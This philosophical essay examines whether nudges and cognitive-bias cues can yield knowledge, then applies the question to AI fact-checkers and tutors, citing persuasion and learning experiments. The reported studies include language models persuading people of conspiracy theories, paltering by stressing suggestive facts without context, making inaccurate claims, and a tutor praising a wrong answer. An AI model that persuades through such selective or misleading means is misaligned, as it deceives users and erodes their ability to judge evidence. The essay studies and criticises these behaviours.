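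Matheson and Joly Chock prefer to explain knowledge gained through nudges in terms of evidence. On a doxastic account of basing, Mia's belief is based on her evidence as long as she thinks the evidence supports it, whatever caused the belief. Grundmann objects that someone can think two of her reasons for a belief are good and still hold it because of only one of them.

Their other suggestion is a moderate causal account. It requires the evidence to play a strong enough part in causing the belief, but allows a bias to be the final trigger. Almost all our beliefs have some causes besides evidence, so a stricter account would leave us with few justified ones. Grundmann accepts that a nudge could work like this but doubts that nudges usually do. For example, the photographs would have convinced Mia even if she had never had any evidence against John.

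### Removing what blocks the evidence

Piedrahita and Vermaire find these explanations too generous. In their counterexample, the prosecution exploits a juror's racism to convince him, correctly, that a defendant is guilty. The same prejudice makes him think that the evidence in court supports the verdict, which it does. These prosecutors use racist appeals only against guilty people. The juror's belief is therefore safe if his method includes the prosecutors, and he has the belief about his evidence that a doxastic account of basing requires. But he doesn't seem to know that the defendant is guilty. Disgust at racism may explain some of this reaction, but he still seems to lack knowledge if we imagine that his prejudice is just a distrust of men with beards.

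They also reject the idea that a belief can be knowledge when a bias was its final trigger. An irrational influence doesn't stop a belief from being knowledge if the person's reasons would have been enough without it. Someone who tends to blame thieves whenever he loses something can still know that a pickpocket robbed him if he sees it happen on security footage. But it doesn't follow that a bias can turn an undecided person into one who knows. By this standard, the underreacting listener in the earlier worked example ends up with a credence that her evidence supports but that isn't doxastically justified, because the cue caused half of the change.

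Piedrahita and Vermaire think a nudge can produce knowledge without any of these assumptions. Suppose a woman has good evidence for a truth and would normally believe it because of that evidence, but certain irrelevant things easily distract her. Ada introduces one of these distractions, which makes the woman less likely to believe the truth, but Zuzu removes it before it has any effect. The woman then considers her evidence and believes the truth because of it.

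Zuzu has nudged her, because removing the distraction made her more likely to believe the truth without giving her a reason to, and left her in control of what she believed. But her belief rests on her evidence, so it can still be knowledge. She was lucky that Zuzu came along, but Piedrahita and Vermaire compare this to the luck of someone who can do his maths homework because he narrowly avoided being starved of oxygen, and who still knows the answers. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock is instead lucky that the method gives a true answer at all.

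They call Zuzu's intervention a de-nudge, one example of an enabling nudge. Like Levy's "nudges to reason", enabling nudges make people more responsive to reasons they already have. In their view, other writers had trouble explaining nudged knowledge because those writers assumed that every nudge produces belief through a special mental process. A nudge can also just let ordinary reasoning go ahead.

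Matheson and Joly Chock noted that a nudge may help someone's reasons overcome a bias that was blocking them, and Grundmann agrees that such a nudge is compatible with a belief based on evidence. They still disagree about how many real nudges work this way. For a particular nudge, we can ask what the listener would have believed given the same nudge but no evidence. The woman whom Zuzu helped would have had nothing to base a belief on, while Mia would have thought John guilty anyway. Alicia could have acted more like Zuzu by replacing heroic portraits of John with ordinary photographs, if that had been enough to make the members consider the evidence.

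The three test cases divide much as they did for Levy's nudges to reason. The cues in FRAME and SOCIAL PROOF can lead to knowledge when they help the listener respond to evidence she already has. The learner in ANCHOR gains knowledge only if she treats the number as information from a tutor she has reason to trust.

### Cues that work equally well for falsehoods

Alicia's photographs would have made John look just as guilty if he had been innocent. This is the basis of the symmetry objection, which says that a cue that works equally well for truths and falsehoods gives the listener no way to tell a good influencer from a bad one. Grundmann himself makes part of this point when he describes frames as "credibility magnets" that people attach to both true and false claims.

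Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the speakers she meets promote truths and half promote falsehoods. A cue persuades her 40 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false, because her judgement does nothing to filter out bad cues. Half the beliefs she gets from cues are then true. Arguments also persuade her 40 percent of the time when the claim is true, but only 10 percent of the time when it is false, because good evidence for falsehoods is harder to find and her judgement filters out some bad arguments. Four fifths of the beliefs she gets from arguments are therefore true. If nine in ten speakers promote truths, the share of true beliefs rises to 90 percent for cues and 97 percent for arguments.

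A belief produced by a bias is more plausibly knowledge if its source is reliable. If Alicia were the only person who ever influenced Mia, Mia's beliefs would be true, and on Grundmann's view she wouldn't need to be able to tell that Alicia was reliable. But a less scrupulous person might easily have been given Alicia's job, so Mia's method is unsafe if it is being steered by the court's press office. To call it safe, we would need a reason to describe it as being steered by Alicia in particular. This is the generality problem again. Grundmann says he has no convincing solution to it, though he points to several proposals by others.

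One could also reply that we depend on other people's honesty whenever they tell us something, and that a good liar can sound like an expert. But Matheson and Joly Chock point out that testimony at least gives the listener a reason to believe it. She can discount that reason if she distrusts the speaker, whereas Mia doesn't know how much the photographs affected her. So a source's reliability answers the symmetry objection only if the listener would respond less when the source became less reliable.

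### How long such beliefs last

Beliefs that rest on cues may also be easy to reverse. If John's party published a picture of him comforting a sick child, Mia might change her mind again. She has never taken in the evidence, so she would have nothing to weigh against the new picture.

The best-known psychological theory here is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It predicts that attitudes people form by thinking about arguments last longer and resist attack better than attitudes they form from superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested this by comparing people who enjoy thinking with people who don't. An advertisement for an answering machine left both groups with similarly favorable attitudes, but two days later the attitudes of those who enjoy thinking had faded less. In another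 experiment, a message about a food additive persuaded both groups, but those who enjoy thinking were better at resisting an opposing message afterward. These results fit the theory, but the groups may have differed in other ways, and the first experiment followed attitudes for only two days.

Evidence about nudges is less clear. Fratantonio cites a study suggesting that whether a nudge's effect lasts after the nudge ends depends on the behavior. The AI conversations that reduced belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months relied on arguments, but the experiment didn't compare them with cues. If the effects of cues do fade quickly, a speaker who wants a lasting change has to keep using them, and the long-run objections to nudging are mostly about repeated use.

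### What repeated nudging does to judgement

*Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World* (Meehan, 2024) discusses traits, attitudes and ways of thinking that make people bad at gaining or sharing knowledge. In one example, Harry is closed-minded, and his flatmates use nudges to influence where he gets his news. His beliefs may improve, but when the nudges stop, he will be as closed-minded as before.

It can be hard to tell whether a nudge has changed someone's character or only their behavior. In Meehan's example, Michigan began requiring parents to attend an education session before they could exempt their children from vaccination. Exemptions fell by 39 percent statewide. Some parents may have become less dogmatic, but others may just have decided the session wasn't worth the trouble.

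Meehan also argues that repeated nudging can create a new vice, epistemic laziness. Following the philosopher Ian James Kidd, she defines it as a culpable failure to acquire or exercise the abilities that inquiry requires. She thinks this laziness makes people more vulnerable to other vices. The word "culpable" seems too harsh for Harry if he doesn't know that his flatmates are nudging him. The worry about unused abilities also doesn't apply equally to every nudge, because the woman Zuzu helped still had to weigh the evidence herself.

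Riley (2017) argues in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice* that this kind of loss can be an injustice. Riley's "reflective incapacitational injustice" includes putting people at a relative disadvantage in developing their capacity for critical reasoning or in getting opportunities to use it. In an example that Meehan recounts, a university pairs undecided students with advisors, who keep nudging each student toward a course that matches her interests. The course may suit her, but she has lost a chance to work out for herself what to study.

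Riley accepts that nudges are sometimes permissible and even called for, but objects to a general program of well-meaning nudges. Showing that each nudge is harmless by itself wouldn't be enough to justify the program. Whether the result is an injustice or merely a loss seems to depend on who else gets practice in reasoning. If advisors reason with confident students and nudge struggling ones, they will widen the gap between the two groups.

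The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a related worry in 2010. Gingerich (2015) quotes their warning about attempts to undermine someone's control over her deliberation and "her ability to assess for herself her alternatives". Their case doesn't depend on judgement weakening over time, since they grant, in passages Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that exploiting people's flaws might not significantly reduce their ability to make decisions. They still consider it disrespectful, because the nudger tries to substitute his own judgement for the other person's.

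Hausman and Welch are more favorable toward measures that counteract people's flaws without pushing them to a particular choice, such as a cooling-off period, which gives someone time to reconsider a decision. Alicia pushed Mia toward a particular conclusion, so their objection would apply to her even if Mia's judgement never got worse.

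## What the verdicts imply for AI fact-checkers

Grundmann's press officer used photographs because the party's members had already ignored the evidence. An AI fact-checker is usually in a better position because someone has asked it a question and it can answer at length. Researchers have now tested what changes people's minds in these conversations, which determines how much less effective an AI fact-checker would be if it relied on evidence alone.

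### What changes minds in a debunking conversation

In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the model answered those reasons. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reprints the model's instructions, which were to "very effectively persuade" people to give up the theory. The instructions referred to the participant's own reasoning but did not require the model to stick to evidence. The effect could therefore have come from the facts, from the model's friendly manner, or from deference to a machine that seemed neutral and well informed.

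In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one ingredient at a time to separate these explanations. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
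| The AI had instructions to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version, the model told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so announcing the AI's aim may have reduced the effect slightly. But at least half the effect very probably remained, so there is little excuse for a fact-checker to hide its aim. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation.

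Political persuasion seems to work similarly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, using a randomly chosen strategy each time. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from psychology, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (sympathetic conversation about personal experience), did worse than that bare instruction. Telling the model to show that other people agreed, a strategy close to social proof, also did worse than supplying information.

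The psychologist Tom Stafford welcomes these results. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that models have no magic words and persuade people as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. This is encouraging, but the models' evidence consisted of factual claims, and not all of them were true. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling another model to use made-up information did not significantly change how persuasive it was.

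A reader can't check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, so their number may work partly as a cue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. AI systems beat elite competitive debaters even after the debaters had practiced against them, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. However, the short answers in *Just the Facts* contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well as the long ones, so quantity can't be the whole explanation, at least when the AI is answering someone's particular reasons.

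### The same model on the other side

If people respond to evidence, it should be harder for an AI to convince them of something false than something true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

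| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 | +4.8 |

Without the instruction about accuracy, the truth had no advantage on average. The instruction cut the harmful effect by more than half and barely affected debunking. The harmful effect shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. But the effect also shrank in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory as instructed.

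The remaining 4.8 points suggest that a rule of accuracy has limits. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 8.2 points. The model apparently did this by paltering, for example by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker that says only true things could mislead people in the same way, so a good process rule must also require it to select evidence fairly.

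Participants also trusted AI slightly more after the conversation, and their trust rose more when the model had argued for the conspiracy theory than when it had argued against it. Wardle and colleagues worry about deference to machine authority, because some users may imagine that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge and accept its answers without evaluating them. Deference isn't the main reason debunking works. When Costello and colleagues pooled three debunking experiments, belief fell by about 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI, though it fell further among those with more trust. But deference would be reasonable only if it depended on how reliable the AI is, and the participants whose trust rose more were the ones the AI had misled.

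### Five designs and three tests

Suppose a fact-checker is right about a rumor and wants to correct a reader who believes it. The table shows the verdicts of three tests on five ways of doing so. The strict process rule forbids any influence that works through a bias, while the endpoint test depends only on whether the reader ends up closer to the belief the full evidence supports.

| Design | Strict process rule | Ideal-deviation view | Endpoint test |
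|---|---|---|---|
| Leading with the true claim | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stating expert consensus | Allowed if the agreement is real evidence | Allowed unless the aim is to make her too sure | Allowed unless it makes her much too sure |
| Choosing a positive frame | Allowed only alongside the negative one | Allowed if it helps her give the risk its proper weight | Allowed if it leaves her closer than the alternative |
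| Showing how many readers changed their minds | Forbidden | Manipulative if the checker knows the number is weak evidence | Allowed if it works |
| Choosing a messenger she trusts | Allowed if the messenger's word is good evidence | Allowed if it gets the evidence a fair hearing | Allowed if it works |

Leading with the true claim is the least controversial option. People tend to find a statement more believable after seeing or hearing it several times, even when they know enough to reject it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as one reason why misinformation persists. A headline that repeats a rumor may therefore strengthen belief in the rumor a little. Since something has to come first, even a strict rule can let the checker open with the truth. A strict rule would not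 let the checker repeat the truth six times to make it feel familiar, though an endpoint test might.

Expert consensus is usually good evidence, and if anything, people seem to give it too little weight. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell further in conversations where the AI relied more on credible sources and expert agreement, although this is only a correlation. A filter for conformity pressure might block appeals to expert consensus if it can't distinguish "most climatologists have concluded this" from "most people like you believe this". For frames, a fact-checker can usually satisfy all three tests by giving both figures.

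Citing the number of readers who changed their minds is harder to defend. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 23 percent of the believers who discussed their theory with the AI crossed from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side. A fact-checker could truthfully announce that nearly one in four believers changed their minds after talking to it. But a chatbot promoting the same theory might convert a similar number of people, since the standard GPT-4o moved people about equally far in either direction. The number mostly measures how persuasive the chatbot is, and citing it draws attention away from the other three quarters. If the number makes a reader more confident, nearly all of that change is excess shift, and the fact-checker could use the number freely only under an endpoint test.

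### Choosing who delivers the correction

Levy's main example of a nudge to reason was a correction from someone with no interest in making it, such as a Republican who debunks a rumor about a Democratic health care reform. The earlier objection was that a speaker can search for such a person, which makes the correction weaker evidence. Suppose each Republican politician has a 4 percent chance of publicly rejecting the rumor if it is false and a 1 percent chance if it is true. If a reader's own senator rejects it, the odds that the rumor is false quadruple. But a fact-checker that can search the statements of 1,000 such politicians will almost certainly find a rejection whether the rumor is true or false, so the quotation it finds is almost no evidence that the rumor is false.

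An AI can run this search separately for every reader, quoting a Republican to Republicans and a Democrat to Democrats. Each reader then thinks she has come across a surprising admission. The AI can restore some of the missing evidence by saying how it chose the quotation and how many politicians from the same party said the opposite. If the AI posed as a Republican, it would fail every test, because the reader would have a false belief about who is talking to her.

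Part of the interest in trusted messengers came from the fear that ordinary corrections strengthen false beliefs. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" among conservatives, who became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported that they had tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired. Wardle and colleagues describe the evidence as contested and think corrections may still entrench false beliefs in some groups. Even so, backfire is not the normal response to a correction, so a fact-checker can't assume that plain evidence will do harm.

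In *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (2024), the philosopher Tyler Porter argues that people look for ability, benevolence and integrity when they decide whom to believe, and that a manipulator can fake all three. Someone who trusts the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones will take a fact-check that contradicts him as a reason to distrust the fact-checker. Porter recommends undercutting that trust instead of disputing the manipulator's claims one at a time.

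A process rule should allow this if the checker uses evidence, such as a record of the broadcaster's failed predictions. It should forbid giving the AI a warm personality and a display of shared values so that she will transfer her trust to it. Those tactics may also be unnecessary, given how far belief fell even among people who distrust AI. However, those participants had agreed to join a study and were not necessarily loyal to any one manipulator, so they may have been easier to reach than the people Porter has in mind.

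### When the fact-checker is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the fact-checker has the right answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report from November 2026, described how badly chatbots were answering questions about the American midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, about 14 percent of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and about 6 percent could have misled a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

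NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) similarly reports that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* describes polling in which 43 percent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

A push from such a source may or may not help, depending on how often readers were already right. In a simple model, each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the reader's. The checker makes a difference only when the two disagree. Suppose that a cue then persuades 40 percent of readers whether the checker is right or wrong, while evidence persuades 40 percent when the checker is right but only 20 percent when it is wrong, because bad evidence is less convincing. That two-to-one ratio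 is close to the ratio between GPT-4o's effects in debunking and promoting conspiracies when it had to be accurate.

| Readers right beforehand | Checker right | Readers right after a cue | Readers right after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 67% | 81% | 87% |

A cue makes true beliefs more common only if the checker is right more often than its readers on the kind of question at issue. When a checker that is right 86 percent of the time disagrees with readers who are right 90 percent of the time, the checker is wrong in 59 percent of those disagreements. Evidence can help even when the checker is somewhat less accurate than its readers. With these numbers, a checker that is right 86 percent of the time improves the beliefs of readers who are right up to about 92 percent of the time. But evidence also does harm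 if the checker is inaccurate enough, as the last row shows.

The advantage of evidence also depends on whether readers can tell good evidence from bad. Someone who asks for a registration deadline and gets a confident wrong date has nothing to compare it with, so she will probably accept it as readily as the right one. An instruction to use only accurate information doesn't help here. It worked in the conspiracy experiment because the model could mostly distinguish false claims from true ones, but a chatbot with last year's deadline may present it as accurate. A link to the state's election office would help, because the reader could then find the mistake. The chatbot could also say when it last checked the date.

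Scale makes these errors worse. A neighbor who is wrong about the deadline misleads a few people, and other neighbors will contradict him, but a chatbot may give the same wrong date to everyone who asks. If it also uses cues to make people more confident in its answer, fewer of them will look the date up.

The error rate affects the three tests differently. A strict process rule forbids the cue whatever the error rate. Under an endpoint test, the same cue may be acceptable from one chatbot but not from another, and the verdict may reverse when a deadline changes. On the ideal-deviation view, an honest mistake isn't manipulation. But a checker that knows it is wrong about one answer in seven, and has no special reason to be sure of this one, should not try to make the reader more than about 86 percent confident on its word alone. Using a cue to make her certain is manipulation even if the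 answer is right, because the checker is trying to make her more confident than the evidence warrants.

### Readers whom evidence does not move

A fact-checker that uses only evidence will fail with many people. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, 474 of the 1,058 participants who heard evidence and explained their reactions to it (45 percent) were no less convinced of their conspiracy theory than before. In transcripts of the 2024 experiment, Wardle and colleagues found that some participants called the chatbot naive for trusting official sources, and one told it, "I can't argue with a computer."

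There is a serious case for using cues on such people. Some of them, like Judith, may respond only to a second bias. Their mistakes can lead them to miss a vote or leave their children unvaccinated. People who spread rumors use every technique they can find, so a fact-checker that refuses to do the same may leave the most vulnerable readers under their influence. A checker that puts the purity of its methods ahead of someone else's health could seem self-indulgent.

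This argument depends on cues persuading people when evidence has failed, and nobody seems to have shown that they do. When the AI in *Just the Facts* had to persuade without evidence, only 6 percent of those who leaned toward their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 17 percent in the standard version. But the version without evidence relied on stories and appeals to feeling, so its result is weak evidence about anchors or social proof. It also used these methods on everyone, not just on people who had rejected the evidence. An experiment that gave people evidence first, then tried a cue on those who rejected it, would settle the matter.

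Such an experiment would still leave the problem that a reader who rejects the checker's evidence may be right. In the example where readers were right 90 percent of the time and the checker 86 percent, the checker was wrong in 59 percent of disagreements. Among readers who still disagree after seeing its evidence, it is wrong in 66 percent of cases, because the evidence persuades a larger share of the mistaken readers than of the correct ones. A checker that turned to cues whenever evidence failed would therefore be using them on the group in which it was most likely to be wrong. This is less of a worry on a question such as whether the moon landings happened, where the checker's chance of error is tiny. But the policy would have to identify such questions very reliably, which is difficult because a confident checker tends to classify every question that way.

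A checker whose first answer fails can try better evidence, which also makes the choice less stark. It can ask the reader which of her reasons matters most to her and address that reason. It can remove a distraction, as Zuzu did, by giving both figures or taking the rumor out of the headline. It can also quote someone she has good reason to trust and explain how it found the quotation. These methods make people more responsive to reasons, and the checker can use them openly.

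Good evidence may also leave people dependent on whoever supplies it. In a small four-week study, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake, with help from a chatbot that argued from facts. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they used it, but by the fourth week their unaided judgements of new items were 15.3 percent less accurate than at the start.

Even so, it seems right for a general-purpose fact-checker to use only evidence, with some freedom over order, wording and messenger. The experiments suggest that this rule gives up little persuasive power on average, and it limits the damage when the checker is wrong. Some readers will keep false beliefs that a well-chosen cue might have changed. The checker can still give them its sources and say honestly how sure it is, in case they come back to the question.

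## What the verdicts imply for AI tutors

Carroll and colleagues describe software that learns which order of maths exercises helps students most. Its training rewards it for changing what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. So an AI tutor can't be manipulative merely because it aims to influence the learner. Carroll and colleagues add that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

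Someone who asks a fact-checker about a vaccine wants an answer, while someone who signs up for lessons wants to get better at something. This gives a tutor more freedom to hold back an answer or set a problem it expects the learner to get wrong, which would be odd in a fact-checker. But the tutor also has to achieve more, because a learner who leaves with only the right answer hasn't got what she came for. Many learners are also children whose school chose the tutor, and nobody can assume they have agreed to techniques they have never heard of.

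### Two learners with the same answer

Suppose Ana and Ben would each have guessed that 45 percent of United Nations members are African. Ana's tutor uses the method in ANCHOR and asks whether the figure is more or less than 30 percent. She settles on 30. Ben's tutor tells him that there are 193 members, shows him an unlabeled map and asks him to count the African countries. He counts 57, a few too many, and works out that this is about 30 percent. The true figure is 28 percent, so both answers are close.

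The tutors then ask, without giving any help, what percentage of members are in South America. Ben counts 12 countries and says 6 percent, which is right. Ana knows that South America has fewer countries than Africa, so she goes down from 30 and says 20. The number that helped her with Africa may have made this guess worse.

Both learners pass an endpoint test on the question about Africa. The test distinguishes them only if it also includes the question about South America. A test for tutors should include such questions, because a lesson is meant to teach the learner to answer them. So even someone who judges influence purely by its results has a reason to object to Ana's lesson, though they might not have objected to the same influence from a fact-checker.

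Ana's tutor could offer her another well-chosen number for South America. But if its numbers are always close to the truth, she may notice after a few lessons and start repeating them. The tutor would then no longer be exploiting a bias, because she would be responding to good evidence. But it would in effect be giving her the answers.

### What learners can do when the AI is gone

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48 percent with the ordinary version and by 127 percent with the hints. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17 percent worse than students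 who had never had it. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in adults who worked on fractions. In its second experiment, with 585 people, those who had just lost access to GPT-5 solved 71 percent of the final problems, while those who had worked without it solved 77 percent. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference.

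An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them, but the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this result.

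How well a tutor appears to work depends greatly on which question researchers use to measure learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 on a maths platform. Pupils who got a question wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's model LearnLM, in which a human tutor checked the model's messages before they were sent. The table shows the percentage who then answered correctly.

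| Help after the mistake | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0 | 66.2 |

Human tutors beat the hints by about 26 points on the repeated question but by less than 5 on the next topic. A study that measured only the repeated question would have greatly overstated how much the pupils had learned. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, since the data are also compatible with no difference.

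Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, most directly compared giving people answers with guiding their reasoning. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, participants saw the correct equation, a general explanation or an explanation of their own error, or they chatted with a Socratic tutor, which asked questions to lead them to the answer. Everyone then tried altered versions of the problems without help, such as a yard with two gates instead of one.

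On these problems, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups who had read explanations, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The advantage did not extend to a problem that combined several skills, and the Socratic sessions took nearly twice as long. Neither kind of explanation reliably beat showing people the correct equation. All of these participants had to attempt each problem first, so seeing the answer may do little harm unless it replaces a real attempt.

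Larger trials point in a similar direction but can't isolate the cause. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which instructors designed their own AI tools for classes with 7,200 students in total. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the instructors made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before they got answers, but the designs differed in many other ways.

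A tutor that withholds answers can also fail because students ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years while students practiced with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what would be expected from the same practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default. This is a nudge, but it only puts help in front of students, who still have to do the reasoning.

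None of these trials tested an anchor, a report about classmates or a favorable frame on its own, so they are evidence about cues only to the extent that a cue works like an answer. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose that AI systems make "constructive and positive use" of cognitive biases, and ask whether systems could learn to frame explanations so that people trust them more. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea. In a tutor, such a frame would also make a wrong explanation more convincing. Gulati and colleagues also suggest presenting information in ways that reduce anchoring and framing effects, which seems a better use of the same research.

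### What most of the class chose

Suppose an AI tutor truthfully tells a student that 70 percent of her classmates chose answer B, and B is correct. She now believes B is correct, but only because most of them chose it. This may be reasonable, since the answers of classmates who worked separately are some evidence. She may also want to avoid being the odd one out, like some of the participants in Asch's experiments. Either way, she hasn't learned why B is correct, so knowing what her classmates chose won't help her solve a changed version of the problem.

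Teachers have done something similar for years with clickers, handheld devices that let a whole class answer a question at once. In *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?*, Perez, Strauss and colleagues studied the practice in an introductory biology course. Some sections saw a bar graph of the class's answers before discussing the question and answering again, and others did not. Students who saw the graph were 30 percent more likely to switch from a less common answer to the most common one. *Instructional Interactions*, a guide for teachers, warns that the graph may make discussion less valuable.

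An AI tutor could show a student one classmate's argument for B and another's argument for C, and ask her which is right, so that she learns from her classmates' reasons. This would be better than telling her which answer most of them chose. If the tutor always reported the majority's answer, it would push students toward the most popular mistakes, and teachers often choose a question because many students get it wrong. If it reported the majority's answer only when it was right, students would soon work out that any answer it reports is correct, and it would again be giving them the answers.

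### Favorable but true encouragement

Suppose a student solved four problems out of ten last week and six out of ten this week. Her credence that she can solve the next one is 0.4, although her recent record supports about 0.6. The tutor tells her that she solved two more problems than last week and doesn't mention the four she got wrong. Her credence rises to 0.6.

She now believes she has a decent chance with the next problem, partly because her improvement is real evidence and partly because the tutor chose which half of her record to mention. The encouragement doesn't teach her how to solve a changed problem, but it may determine whether she tries. On the ideal-deviation view, the encouragement is as innocent as FRAME, because it brings her closer to the belief her evidence supports.

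A belief about one's own ability, unlike a belief about the United Nations, can help to make itself true. If the tutor raises the student's credence to 0.7, she will be overconfident at first. But if her new confidence leads her to practice more, her success rate may rise to 70 percent by the end of the week, which would make her belief accurate. A tutor could use this possibility to excuse almost any flattery. But extra confidence can also persuade a student that she doesn't need to practice, and the tutor can't be sure in advance which effect it will have, so it has good reason to stay close to what her record supports.

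Real AI tutors already frame mistakes generously. In a sample chat from Asher and colleagues, a participant submits a wrong equation, and the tutor replies, "You're off to a great start by using the variables x and y!" The problem had instructed participants to use those variables. The tutor never says that the equation is wrong, but its next questions lead the participant to a correct one. The Socratic group found the practice less frustrating than the groups who read explanations, but the experiment can't show whether the praise contributed to that difference.

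Within the Socratic group, people who corrected more of their errors with the tutor's help also felt better prepared for the test and did better on it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tutor could also help an underconfident student by guiding her to a success of her own. That success is evidence of her ability only if the problem was hard enough. A tutor that secretly chose a problem anyone could solve would be exaggerating her ability, even if it never commented on it.

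### A tutor that asks questions

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) offers a model for AI that influences people without taking over their judgement. Koralus wants AI systems to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the central questions and reach a view of their own. The aim is for a person's judgement to reach what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, where it would stay the same whichever further relevant questions the person considered.

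Ana's estimate is not in equilibrium, because she might abandon it if someone asked her which countries she was counting. The paper also has an example close to SOCIAL PROOF. A hurried customer of a food delivery service would normally order fish and vegetables, and would still do so after long reflection. But a large sign shows what is most popular in the area, and the customer orders that instead for fear of missing out.

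A tutor can ask questions without being Socratic. For example, asking "Is it more or less than 30 percent?" can pull a student's estimate toward 30 percent. Koralus accepts that manipulative rhetoric can take the form of a question, and holds that a question respects someone's autonomy only if it helps her toward a judgement that would survive further questions.

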